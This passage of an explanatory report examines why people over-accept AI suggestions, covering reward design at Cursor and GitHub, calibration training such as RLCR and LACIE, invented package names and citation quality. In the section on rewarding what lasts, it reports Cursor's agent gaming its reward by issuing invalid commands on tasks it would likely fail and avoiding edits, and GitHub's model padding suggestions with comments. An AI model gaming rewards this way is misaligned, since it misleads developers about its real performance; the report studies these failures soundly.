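The researchers call rejections within 0.3 seconds "blind" because the developer had no time to read the suggestion. These explain little of the improvement, since excluding them would raise the no-delay acceptance rate only to 5.3%. A more likely explanation is that a tool responding to every keystroke records many rejections while the developer types a single line. The phases also ran one after another, so the developers' tasks or familiarity with the tool may have changed.

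The study didn't check whether accepted suggestions were correct. A delay might reduce over-acceptance by giving people time to finish a thought, since many of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed abandoned their own thoughts when a suggestion appeared. But it might also increase over-acceptance by offering help just when people are stuck.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that GitHub also reduced interruptions with a rule against showing an ignored suggestion again. The rule cut dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4%, with no change to the model.

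### Gmail's missing pronouns

Developers sometimes withhold a whole category of suggestions, whatever the model's confidence. In January 2018, a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Chen and colleagues found that it suggested "her" for a nurse. Google's engineers tried several workarounds, but none was free of bias or worth adopting, according to the Reuters report in Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, so they blocked every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun. "The only reliable technique we have is to be conservative," said Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering. Google told Mashable that the block was already active when Smart Compose launched that May.

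A confidence threshold would not have solved this problem. Suppose 85% of the investors in people's emails were men. A well-calibrated model would give "him" a probability of 85%, which passes the 83% threshold in the earlier example, so it would suggest "him" every time and be wrong about every woman. The average error rate would look acceptable because it doesn't show that all the errors are about women.

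The block barely inconvenienced users, because it affected fewer than 1% of the suggestions Smart Compose would have made and a pronoun takes only a moment to type. Google could also enforce it with a short list of words. A developer could use the same approach for doses in replies to patients, but not for reversed comparisons in code, because a word list can't distinguish a wrong `>=` from a right one.

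### Training a model when to stay silent

A filter can withhold weak suggestions without changing the model. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found one in Copilot that scored each situation using 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes this filter and explains why Cursor instead trained its Tab model to avoid making unwanted suggestions.

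Cursor used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. The rewards were based on users' responses to suggestions. In Jackson and colleagues' simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing.

More generally, let the reward for acceptance be $a$, the penalty for rejection $r$, and the chance of acceptance $q$. Showing the suggestion earns, on average:

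$$aq - r(1-q) = (a+r)q - r$$

This is above zero when $q > r/(a+r)$. With Cursor's numbers, the threshold is 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. The editor doesn't need this threshold programmed in, because a model that maximises its reward will make no suggestion below it. Cursor's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's length and for jumps to other parts of the code.

The method needs responses to the current version of the model, since feedback on an old version is of little use in predicting what the new one will do. Cursor therefore released new versions to users throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the data for the next update. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so data was plentiful.

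The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. GitHub reports a similar pattern for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes near the cursor or elsewhere in the file. Developers had complained of too many suggestions, so GitHub trained the model on more cases where the right response was to leave the code alone. The last column below multiplies the change in the number of suggestions by the change in acceptance rate, assuming that both are relative to the previous model and that the tool had as many chances to make suggestions as before.

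| New model | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Except in April, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer to reject. That makes the tools less distracting, but neither company reports how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong.

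### How acceptance rewards plausible errors

Suppose 40% of users would accept a conventional-looking suggestion with a reversed comparison, and 30% would accept a correct alternative that uses an unfamiliar function. A reward based on acceptance would favour the incorrect suggestion.

| | Users who accept | Average reward, 25% threshold | Average reward, 35% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong | 40% | +0.15 | +0.05 |
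| Right but unfamiliar | 30% | +0.05 | −0.05 |

With the 25% threshold, the wrong line gets three times the reward of the right one. Changing $a$ and $r$ can't reverse the order, because the average reward always rises with the chance of acceptance. A 35% threshold is worse, because the model would show the wrong line and withhold the right one. With the times used above for ordinary code, the wrong line would slow users down by 26 seconds on average, and the right one would save them 1 second.

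Acceptance is still a useful reward if users are reasonably good judges. Users who accept 60% of correct suggestions and 30% of wrong ones mostly teach the model to be correct. But they penalise only the errors they notice. Training would therefore remove obvious mistakes fastest and leave the convincing ones, so the over-acceptance rate could rise even as total errors fell.

The published evidence for this effect is indirect. Mozannar and colleagues tested a model of acceptance by using it to select how much of a correct solution to suggest for each of 164 Python problems. When the prompt already included at least one line of the solution, the model selected a fragment from the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it selected a single token. Short fragments are safer to accept but save little work. The experiment shows that selecting for acceptance can favor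 something other than usefulness, but it could not show a preference for errors because every fragment was correct. Röttger's experiment comes closer, since choosing paragraphs that distorted writers' opinions less also made writers accept them less often.

### Rewarding what lasts

Developers could keep measuring after the user presses Tab, rewarding a suggestion only if it stays in the code and treating one that the user soon deletes as a rejection. In the example above, the wrong line would then earn less than the right one if users later deleted more than a quarter of the wrong copies they had accepted, assuming they kept all the right ones. At the 25% threshold, the model would stop suggesting the wrong line if users deleted more than three-eighths of those copies. This reward accounts for errors that people catch after accepting a suggestion, but an error that nobody catches still earns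 the full reward.

A Google experiment provides good evidence that retention measures something acceptance misses. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, randomly assigned 29,000 developers to standard Gemini or a version trained on Google's own code and engineering records. Developers accepted blocks of code from the customised model at a 4.5% higher rate, but the share of accepted code retained in their final submissions rose by 16.8%. Google runs automated tests and has colleagues review code before it is merged, so retention depends on more than the first developer's attention. Most of the use involved agents. The experiment supports retention as a measure, but Google did not train the model to maximise it, so the effects of doing so remain untested here.

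Cursor has trained its coding agent on users' later responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent's edits became 2.28% more likely to persist and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains were modest, and the agent also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that the agent was making far fewer edits.

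GitHub ran into a similar problem when it trained its completion model to produce code that compiles, fits the context and saves effort. An early version padded its suggestions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. For next edit suggestions, it uses a large reasoning model to grade each suggestion against written criteria. Such a grader can penalise an error that most users would accept, provided it detects the error.

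Tests would be a more direct way to avoid rewarding code that only looks right, because a reversed comparison fails a suitable test however natural it looks. But an inline suggestion is often a fragment that can't run by itself. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, concludes that running code is usually too resource-intensive, or gives feedback too rarely, to be the main reward for completion. It recommends comparing suggestions with code that people wrote.

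*NES* (2025) takes that approach for next edits. Its model gets the full reward for exactly matching the developer's real edit, at most half for a similar one, and −1 for anything else. An error gets no extra reward for looking convincing unless the developer made the same mistake. However, a correct solution that differs from the developer's can also score −1, so this reward would discourage correct but unfamiliar lines too. A model developer could keep this reward for everyday training and run tests on the smaller set of suggestions that complete a whole function, where a failed test can override a user's acceptance.

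## Training models to state their confidence

Cursor and GitHub use rewards to train a model on which suggestions to make. Developers can also reward a model for stating accurately how likely its answer is to be right. This training works well on questions that resemble the training data and less well on others. Researchers have mostly tried it on trivia or mathematics questions, and have seldom checked whether people then accept fewer wrong answers.

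### Early attempts

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had language models judge their own answers as true or false and used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. Larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to the summary in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Those formats suit token probabilities because the model picks from a short list, whereas when naming a variable it has to split its probability among several good names.

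The same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state how likely its answer to a question was to be right. The training target was its measured accuracy on each type of question, so if it got 70% of one type right, it should learn to state 70% for that type.

Other researchers asked models how confident they were without training them to state it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) review the results in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Models usually overstated their confidence, and in one study longer reasoning could make reasoning models even more overconfident. But chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

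### Why ordinary training rewards confident guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess for much the same reason that students guess in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly therefore scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and none if it answers "I don't know".

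Deducting points for wrong answers discourages guessing when a model is unsure. If a right answer gained one point and a wrong answer lost three, guessing would score $p - 3(1-p)$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so it would raise the expected score only when $p$ was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of existing benchmarks to change their scoring. They argue that new tests for invented facts would achieve little while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

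Training on human preferences adds to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A reward model trained on their choices will therefore score confident, fluent answers higher. Rewarding a model when users accept its inline suggestions has a similar flaw, since it also favours whatever convinces people.

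*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama models on the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages, with examples that showed the models how to express certainty or doubt. Among answers worded with near-absolute certainty, 15% of GPT-4o's were wrong, compared with 39% of the larger Llama model's and 49% of the smaller one's. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, but the Llama models were about equally accurate regardless of how certain they sounded.

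GPT-4o used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones, while most of its Japanese answers were tentative. Its accuracy varied much less, from 76% in Mandarin to 81% in English. The wording seems to have depended more on the conventions of each language than on how likely the answer was to be right. These models date from 2024, so the error rates are old, but better accuracy alone would not make a model's wording a better guide to whether its answers are right.

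### A reward that makes truthful confidence pay

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that overconfidence costs something. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The first term rewards a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between $q$ and $y$. The total reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one.

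Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The average reward is:

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows the average rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Average reward with RLCR | Average reward for being right only |
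|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 |

When the model states its confidence truthfully, its average reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is right. This rises with $p$, so the reward does not favor a worse answer whose chance of being right is easier to predict.

That protection depends on combining the two terms. Some earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, and Damani and colleagues warn that a capable model could then get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Cursor's coding agent exploited a similar loophole by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

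The Brier score also can't simply be swapped for a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to reward truthful forecasts. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, even with truthful confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0, so a model would score higher by being wrong on purpose whenever its best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this happens because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

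The derivation shows only that a model that can estimate $p$ does best by stating it. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by stating its average accuracy every time, which is calibrated but useless for deciding which suggestions to check. The result also depends on what counts as right. If a developer set $y$ to 1 whenever a user accepted a suggestion, the model would learn to state the chance of acceptance instead of the chance that the suggestion is right.

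### How well calibration rewards work

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed to answer. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

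The table shows each method's accuracy, calibration error (ECE) and discrimination (AUC).

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for being right only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, confidence from its token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
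| Same model, confidence from a second trained model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR made the model almost as accurate and nearly eliminated the calibration error. It also improved calibration on the other datasets, where ordinary training had made it worse. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that RLCR's error of 0.21 on those datasets is still large.

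The 0.03 on HotpotQA makes the method look better than it is. RLCR's Brier score there was 0.21, a skill score of about 0.1, which is a modest improvement over always giving the average accuracy as the confidence. Confidence may also have been easier to judge on this task, because a model can notice that a paragraph is missing, whereas code with a reversed comparison has nothing missing to notice.

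Raw token probabilities ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.69. The probabilities were badly overconfident, but Platt scaling could correct much of that with enough labelled examples. RLCR ranked answers better only on the unfamiliar questions. For a developer whose tool handles one narrow type of suggestion, scaled token probabilities might therefore work nearly as well as RLCR with much less effort.

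In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Using a second model to judge the answers gave the same calibration error and ranked the answers better, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.67, but this approach requires training and running two large models. Training the model on 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis before RLCR also raised the AUC to 0.78. However, its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone, perhaps because the extra training made the model lose some of its earlier abilities.

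Some of the stated confidence levels still contradicted each other. If a model gives two different answers to the same question, at most one can be right, so its confidence in them should not add up to more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. They often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar questions, though by less than after ordinary training.

All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. The experiments can't show how much calibration rewards would improve the far more capable models of late 2026.

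### Confidence within a long text

RLCR gives one confidence score for a whole answer, which is of limited use for a drafted email. If a draft contains five independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. A reader who sees "59%" can't tell which claims to check.

Ekaterina Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) developed a method that uses token probabilities to check each claim separately. At each word, it sorts the other words the model might have written by whether they agree with the claim, contradict it or do neither, and ignores those that do neither. Suppose that after "The museum opened in", the model gives "1932" a probability of 50%, "1933" 20%, and "the", as in "the spring", 30%. Only "1933" contradicts "1932", so the confidence in the year is 50/(50 + 20), or 71%. The confidence in a whole claim is the product of the figures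 for its words.

This helps separate doubt about a fact from free choice of wording, both of which affect generation probability. It needs a second language model to sort the alternatives, which takes time. It would also miss an error that the first model was sure of, because few alternatives would contradict it.

Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues (2023) account for differences in wording by generating several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. The more the answers spread across groups, the less certain the model is. Like R-U-SURE, this method requires extra samples.

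A developer could also have the model state a confidence after each claim and apply the RLCR reward to every one. But adding up the rewards would encourage padding. If the model states its confidence truthfully, a claim with a 20% chance of being right earns $0.2^2$, or 0.04, on average, while leaving it out earns nothing. The developer could solve this by subtracting a fixed penalty for each claim. With a penalty of 0.49, adding a claim would raise the expected total only if its chance of being right was above 70%, since $0.7^2 = 0.49$.

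The same penalty could teach an inline model when to withhold a suggestion. Cursor's reward already does this, but it bases the threshold on how likely the user is to accept the suggestion. A calibration reward with a penalty would base it on how likely the suggestion is to be correct, provided that tests or reviewers labeled suggestions as right or wrong.

### Training for the reader's response

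An accurate confidence score doesn't help readers who ignore it, and a model's tone can mislead them even when it gives no score. Two groups of researchers have therefore included a reader in the training.

In *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), one language model, the speaker, answers trivia questions, and another plays a listener who accepts or rejects each answer. Training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. These are the two good outcomes in the table of four used to measure over-acceptance, so LACIE comes closest of the methods here to training directly for appropriate reliance. The speaker can influence the listener by stating its confidence, but also by using an authoritative tone or adding detail.

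The researchers trained three models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Afterwards, the models' apparent confidence better predicted whether they were right, and they declined to answer more often. The benefit extended to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, although the training had used different questions.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then had people act as the listener. People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the model after LACIE training, and about as many right ones. If an inline tool achieved the same, the over-acceptance rate in the example of 1,000 suggestions would fall from 30% to about 16%, while under-acceptance would stay at 40%. That would raise d′ from 0.78 to about 1.25, almost as much as Mark Y did.

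The gain probably would not carry over in full. People judging trivia answers often have little evidence beyond how the answer sounds, while a programmer can also read the code, which has hardly any tone. In prose, a model that learns to sound authoritative when it is probably right will sound the same when it is confidently wrong, so the errors that remain may be harder to catch.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues instead trained a model to write passages that help readers make good forecasts. A reader uses the model's passage about a topic to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a related question. The model receives a higher reward when the reader gives the true answer a high probability. A passage that gives a 70% chance that a museum opened in 1932 helps the reader more than one that states the wrong year as a fact.

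Using people as the readers would have been too slow for training, so Band and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the reader. It picks out the possible answers in a passage and assigns each a probability. Because a model can learn to exploit the quirks of an artificial reader, they also penalised the language model being trained for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The finished model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, added statements of confidence to its passages. Both simulated readers and people made better-calibrated forecasts with it than with models trained only to be factual, with similar accuracy. The experiment measured forecasts, not whether people accepted suggestions. Someone may correctly estimate a 30% chance of error and still press Tab to avoid the effort of checking.

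These two tests with people matter more for over-acceptance than RLCR's better calibration figures, which compare the model's stated confidence with whether its answers were correct. Neither test involved inline suggestions, and the models were much weaker than those in use in late 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents cover uncertainty. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values on October 29, 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of the values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities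 and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had asked its models to be forthright about their confidence, especially when a reasonable user would find the information surprising or important. It also asked them to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. Developers could override the rule on honesty with explicit instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

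Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. With uncertainty, the difficult cases are those where the model is moderately confident. Few people would object to a model admitting that it has no idea, but it is much less clear whether an email draft should mention that a date has a 75% chance of being right.

In the version of its constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. This is close to a definition of calibration, and it makes hedging too much a fault as well as hedging too little. More broadly, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character.

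Written guidance sets a goal for training but doesn't guarantee the result, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), written by two people who work on the Spec at OpenAI, describes a set of tests for measuring compliance. Compliance is different from calibration. A model that hedged in every answer might satisfy a grader looking for expressions of doubt, but its hedges would help readers no more than the word "Verify" on every directive helped Skitka's students.

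### What is fast enough for an inline suggestion

Most of these methods are too slow to run while somebody types. A model trained with RLCR used an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, including its reasoning and its analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues left out the analysis, the trained model used 113 tokens, compared with 92 for a model with ordinary training, and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The ordinary model used 224 tokens when asked to analyse its uncertainty, and its error was still 0.34. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the training, which adds little delay when the model is used.

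Even the short version is slow by the standards of inline tools. Generating 113 tokens at 200 tokens a second would take more than half a second. The 21 tokens that the short version adds to an ordinary answer would alone take about a tenth of a second, more than Gmail allowed Smart Compose for the whole suggestion.

Hedged wording adds only a few tokens, but in an inline suggestion it becomes part of the user's own document. If a suggested email includes "I think the invoice is due on Friday", the recipient will read the doubt as the sender's. In code, the hedge would be a comment, and comments about possible errors would clutter the file long after someone had checked them. LACIE and linguistic calibration suit chatbots, where the reader knows that the text comes from a model, but an inline tool needs to keep its confidence separate from the text it suggests.

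| Method | What it adds at the moment of suggestion | Shows where the doubt is | Suits inline suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | Well over 100 tokens | No | No |
| RLCR without analysis | About 20 tokens, plus any reasoning | No | Only for longer drafts |
| LACIE or linguistic calibration | A few words in the text itself | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Fadeeva's claim check | A second model that compares alternatives | Yes | Only after a delay |
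| Probe on internal activations | Very little | Yes | Yes |

The probe is the most practical choice for a line of code, but it needs care. A simple one that Damani and colleagues tried on the last layer of their model had an AUC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA. The probe that Gros and Devanbu trained on a middle layer did better, at least on code similar to its training data.

A developer could also combine slow and fast methods. A calibrated reasoning model could rate thousands of past suggestions overnight, using test results where they exist, and the developer could then train a probe to reproduce those ratings in a few milliseconds. The probe would repeat the slower model's systematic errors, so the developer would still need some labels from tests or reviewers to check it.

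Drafted replies allow more time than code completion. An email program can prepare a reply before the recipient opens the message, which leaves plenty of time for an RLCR model to reason or for a claim check on each sentence of the draft. Agents also have time, since users already wait minutes for them to make changes.

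## Showing where a suggestion comes from

A source lets the user check a suggestion, which even a well-calibrated confidence score does not. If a drafted email gives Friday as the due date for an invoice and links to the message that set the date, the user can open that message to confirm it. This works only if the source is good and the user reads it.

A suggestion can be poorly sourced in three ways. The source may not exist, as when a model invents a research paper or a software package. It may exist but not support the claim. Or it may support the claim but still be a poor source to rely on, such as a personal blog cited for the dose of a medicine, or public code whose licence limits what a company may do with a copy. Software can look up a package name in milliseconds, but checking whether a page supports a claim requires reading it, and deciding whether to trust it requires some knowledge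 of the subject.

### How tools attach a source

One method is retrieval-augmented generation. The software runs a search and adds the pages it finds to the model's prompt, and the model cites them as it writes. *MagTrace* (2026) measured the benefit on questions about the magnetic properties of materials. Its citation score, which required the cited papers to exist and support the claim, was 0.425 when the model worked from memory and 0.812 after a single search. A longer search by an agent raised it only to 0.867. Where the cited paper had an abstract to check, the abstract contradicted 17% of the citations from memory and 5% of those from a single search. These papers were all real, so checking that they existed would not have caught the errors.

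An inline tool seldom has time to search the web, so code assistants look for matching code after the model has written a suggestion. Copilot compares the suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of the public repositories on GitHub. When it launched the feature, GitHub (2023) allowed only 10 to 20 milliseconds for the search. Users can block matching suggestions or allow them with a reference to the original files and their licence. Typically, fewer than 1% of suggestions match.

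Copilot records the reference for an inline suggestion only after the user has accepted the code, which is too late to affect that decision. GitHub tells users of Visual Studio Code to find the reference by opening the output window and choosing a log from a menu. Copilot does not check suggestions that the user has altered. Its coding agent can't block matches and highlights them in its session logs instead, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026).

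Amazon Q Developer, the successor to CodeWhisperer, can show the reference earlier, alongside the suggestion. In Visual Studio, the suggestion's description includes the type of reference (AWS's *Using code references*). A guide from the publisher Packt shows a similar label in Visual Studio Code, with the name of the MIT licence above the suggested code. But Amazon will end support for these plugins on April 30, 2027 (AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support*) and is directing users to its newer tool, Kiro. In Kiro, references are off by default, and users who turn them on find them in an output log (Kiro's *Code references*).

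Code references help users comply with licences, but a match with public code is poor evidence that a suggestion works. A common mistake will match more public code than a correct but unusual solution. A match also doesn't prove where the model learned the code, since programmers often write the same short function independently.

### Invented packages

Programmers install much of their code as packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. If a model suggests a package that does not exist, an attacker can register the name and wait for somebody to install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

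Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open model, from DeepSeek, had caught up with the commercial ones, but the lowest rate was no lower than the lowest in 2024. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The models answered without search, and Churilov notes that an agent with search might avoid such errors.

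A tool can look up every package name before showing a suggestion, but this check passes a malicious package once an attacker has registered the name. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's test, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) therefore adds a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry details. Half of the names the paper's detector flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

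The lookup can also raise false alarms, because a Python package's import name can differ from its install name. For example, programmers install PyYAML but import `yaml`. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier list of invented packages for this reason.

These tests don't measure how often programmers install what models suggest. Research papers give a better idea of how often people let invented names through. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology. The share with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that the AI-detection company GPTZero found invented citations in 50 submissions to a machine-learning conference, none of which the reviewers had flagged. Searching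 for the cited titles would have exposed most of these citations.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Search has made invented references less common, but citations to real pages can also mislead. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong et al., 2026) put 11,200 questions from online forums to ten models with web search and examined 761,495 of the resulting citations. In 30.6% of them, the model had distorted the cited page or claimed something that was not on it. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable kind of source for the subject.

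Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 rarely chose unsuitable sources (8.0%) but often misrepresented the sources it cited (42.3%). Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources less often (12.3%) but chose more unsuitable ones (30.1%). A developer who checked only whether sources supported the claims would pick Claude Haiku and might not notice how many of its sources were blogs. The researchers could download only 58% of the cited pages, and they used a language model as the judge, though it agreed well with human reviewers.

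*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on 3,611 health questions in September 2026. It estimates that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

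An overview's accuracy, graded against doctors' criteria, was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. A summary can faithfully repeat a poor source, or make a true statement but link to the wrong page. A developer measuring over-acceptance therefore can't label a suggestion correct just because its citation supports it.

Software can remove some bad citations before anyone sees them. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six systems on whether they could identify which papers in a set came close to answering a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 matches the systems reported. When the systems checked their own matches, they caught 21 of the 26 wrong matches but also rejected three of the 12 correct ones. These rates are rough because there were so few cases, but a second check seems worthwhile wherever there is time for one.

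### How sources affect what people accept

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources help people reject wrong answers. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column of the table shows d′, calculated from the published rates.

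| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that participants agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

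When shown without an explanation, sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. They increased d′ by 0.48, about as much as the imaginary Mark Y did. Explanations mostly made people more likely to agree with Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding a fluent explanation beside a source may therefore remove part of the source's benefit, although participants rated that combination highest.

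Explanations were less persuasive when they contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong answers had contradictory explanations, and those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Still, software could look for contradictions and point them out.

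The benefit of sources would probably be smaller in an everyday tool. All of Theta's sources were real and relevant, and most were accurate, whereas Seo and colleagues found distortion in nearly a third of citations. Theta also gave sources for only half its answers, and 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no sources. Users of a tool that always cites something couldn't rely on missing sources as a reason to reject an answer. Even with good sources, participants accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

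### What people make of source and confidence labels

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied how people interpret sources and confidence labels in chatbots. They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who reads the label this way would have a reason to accept an answer without checking it.

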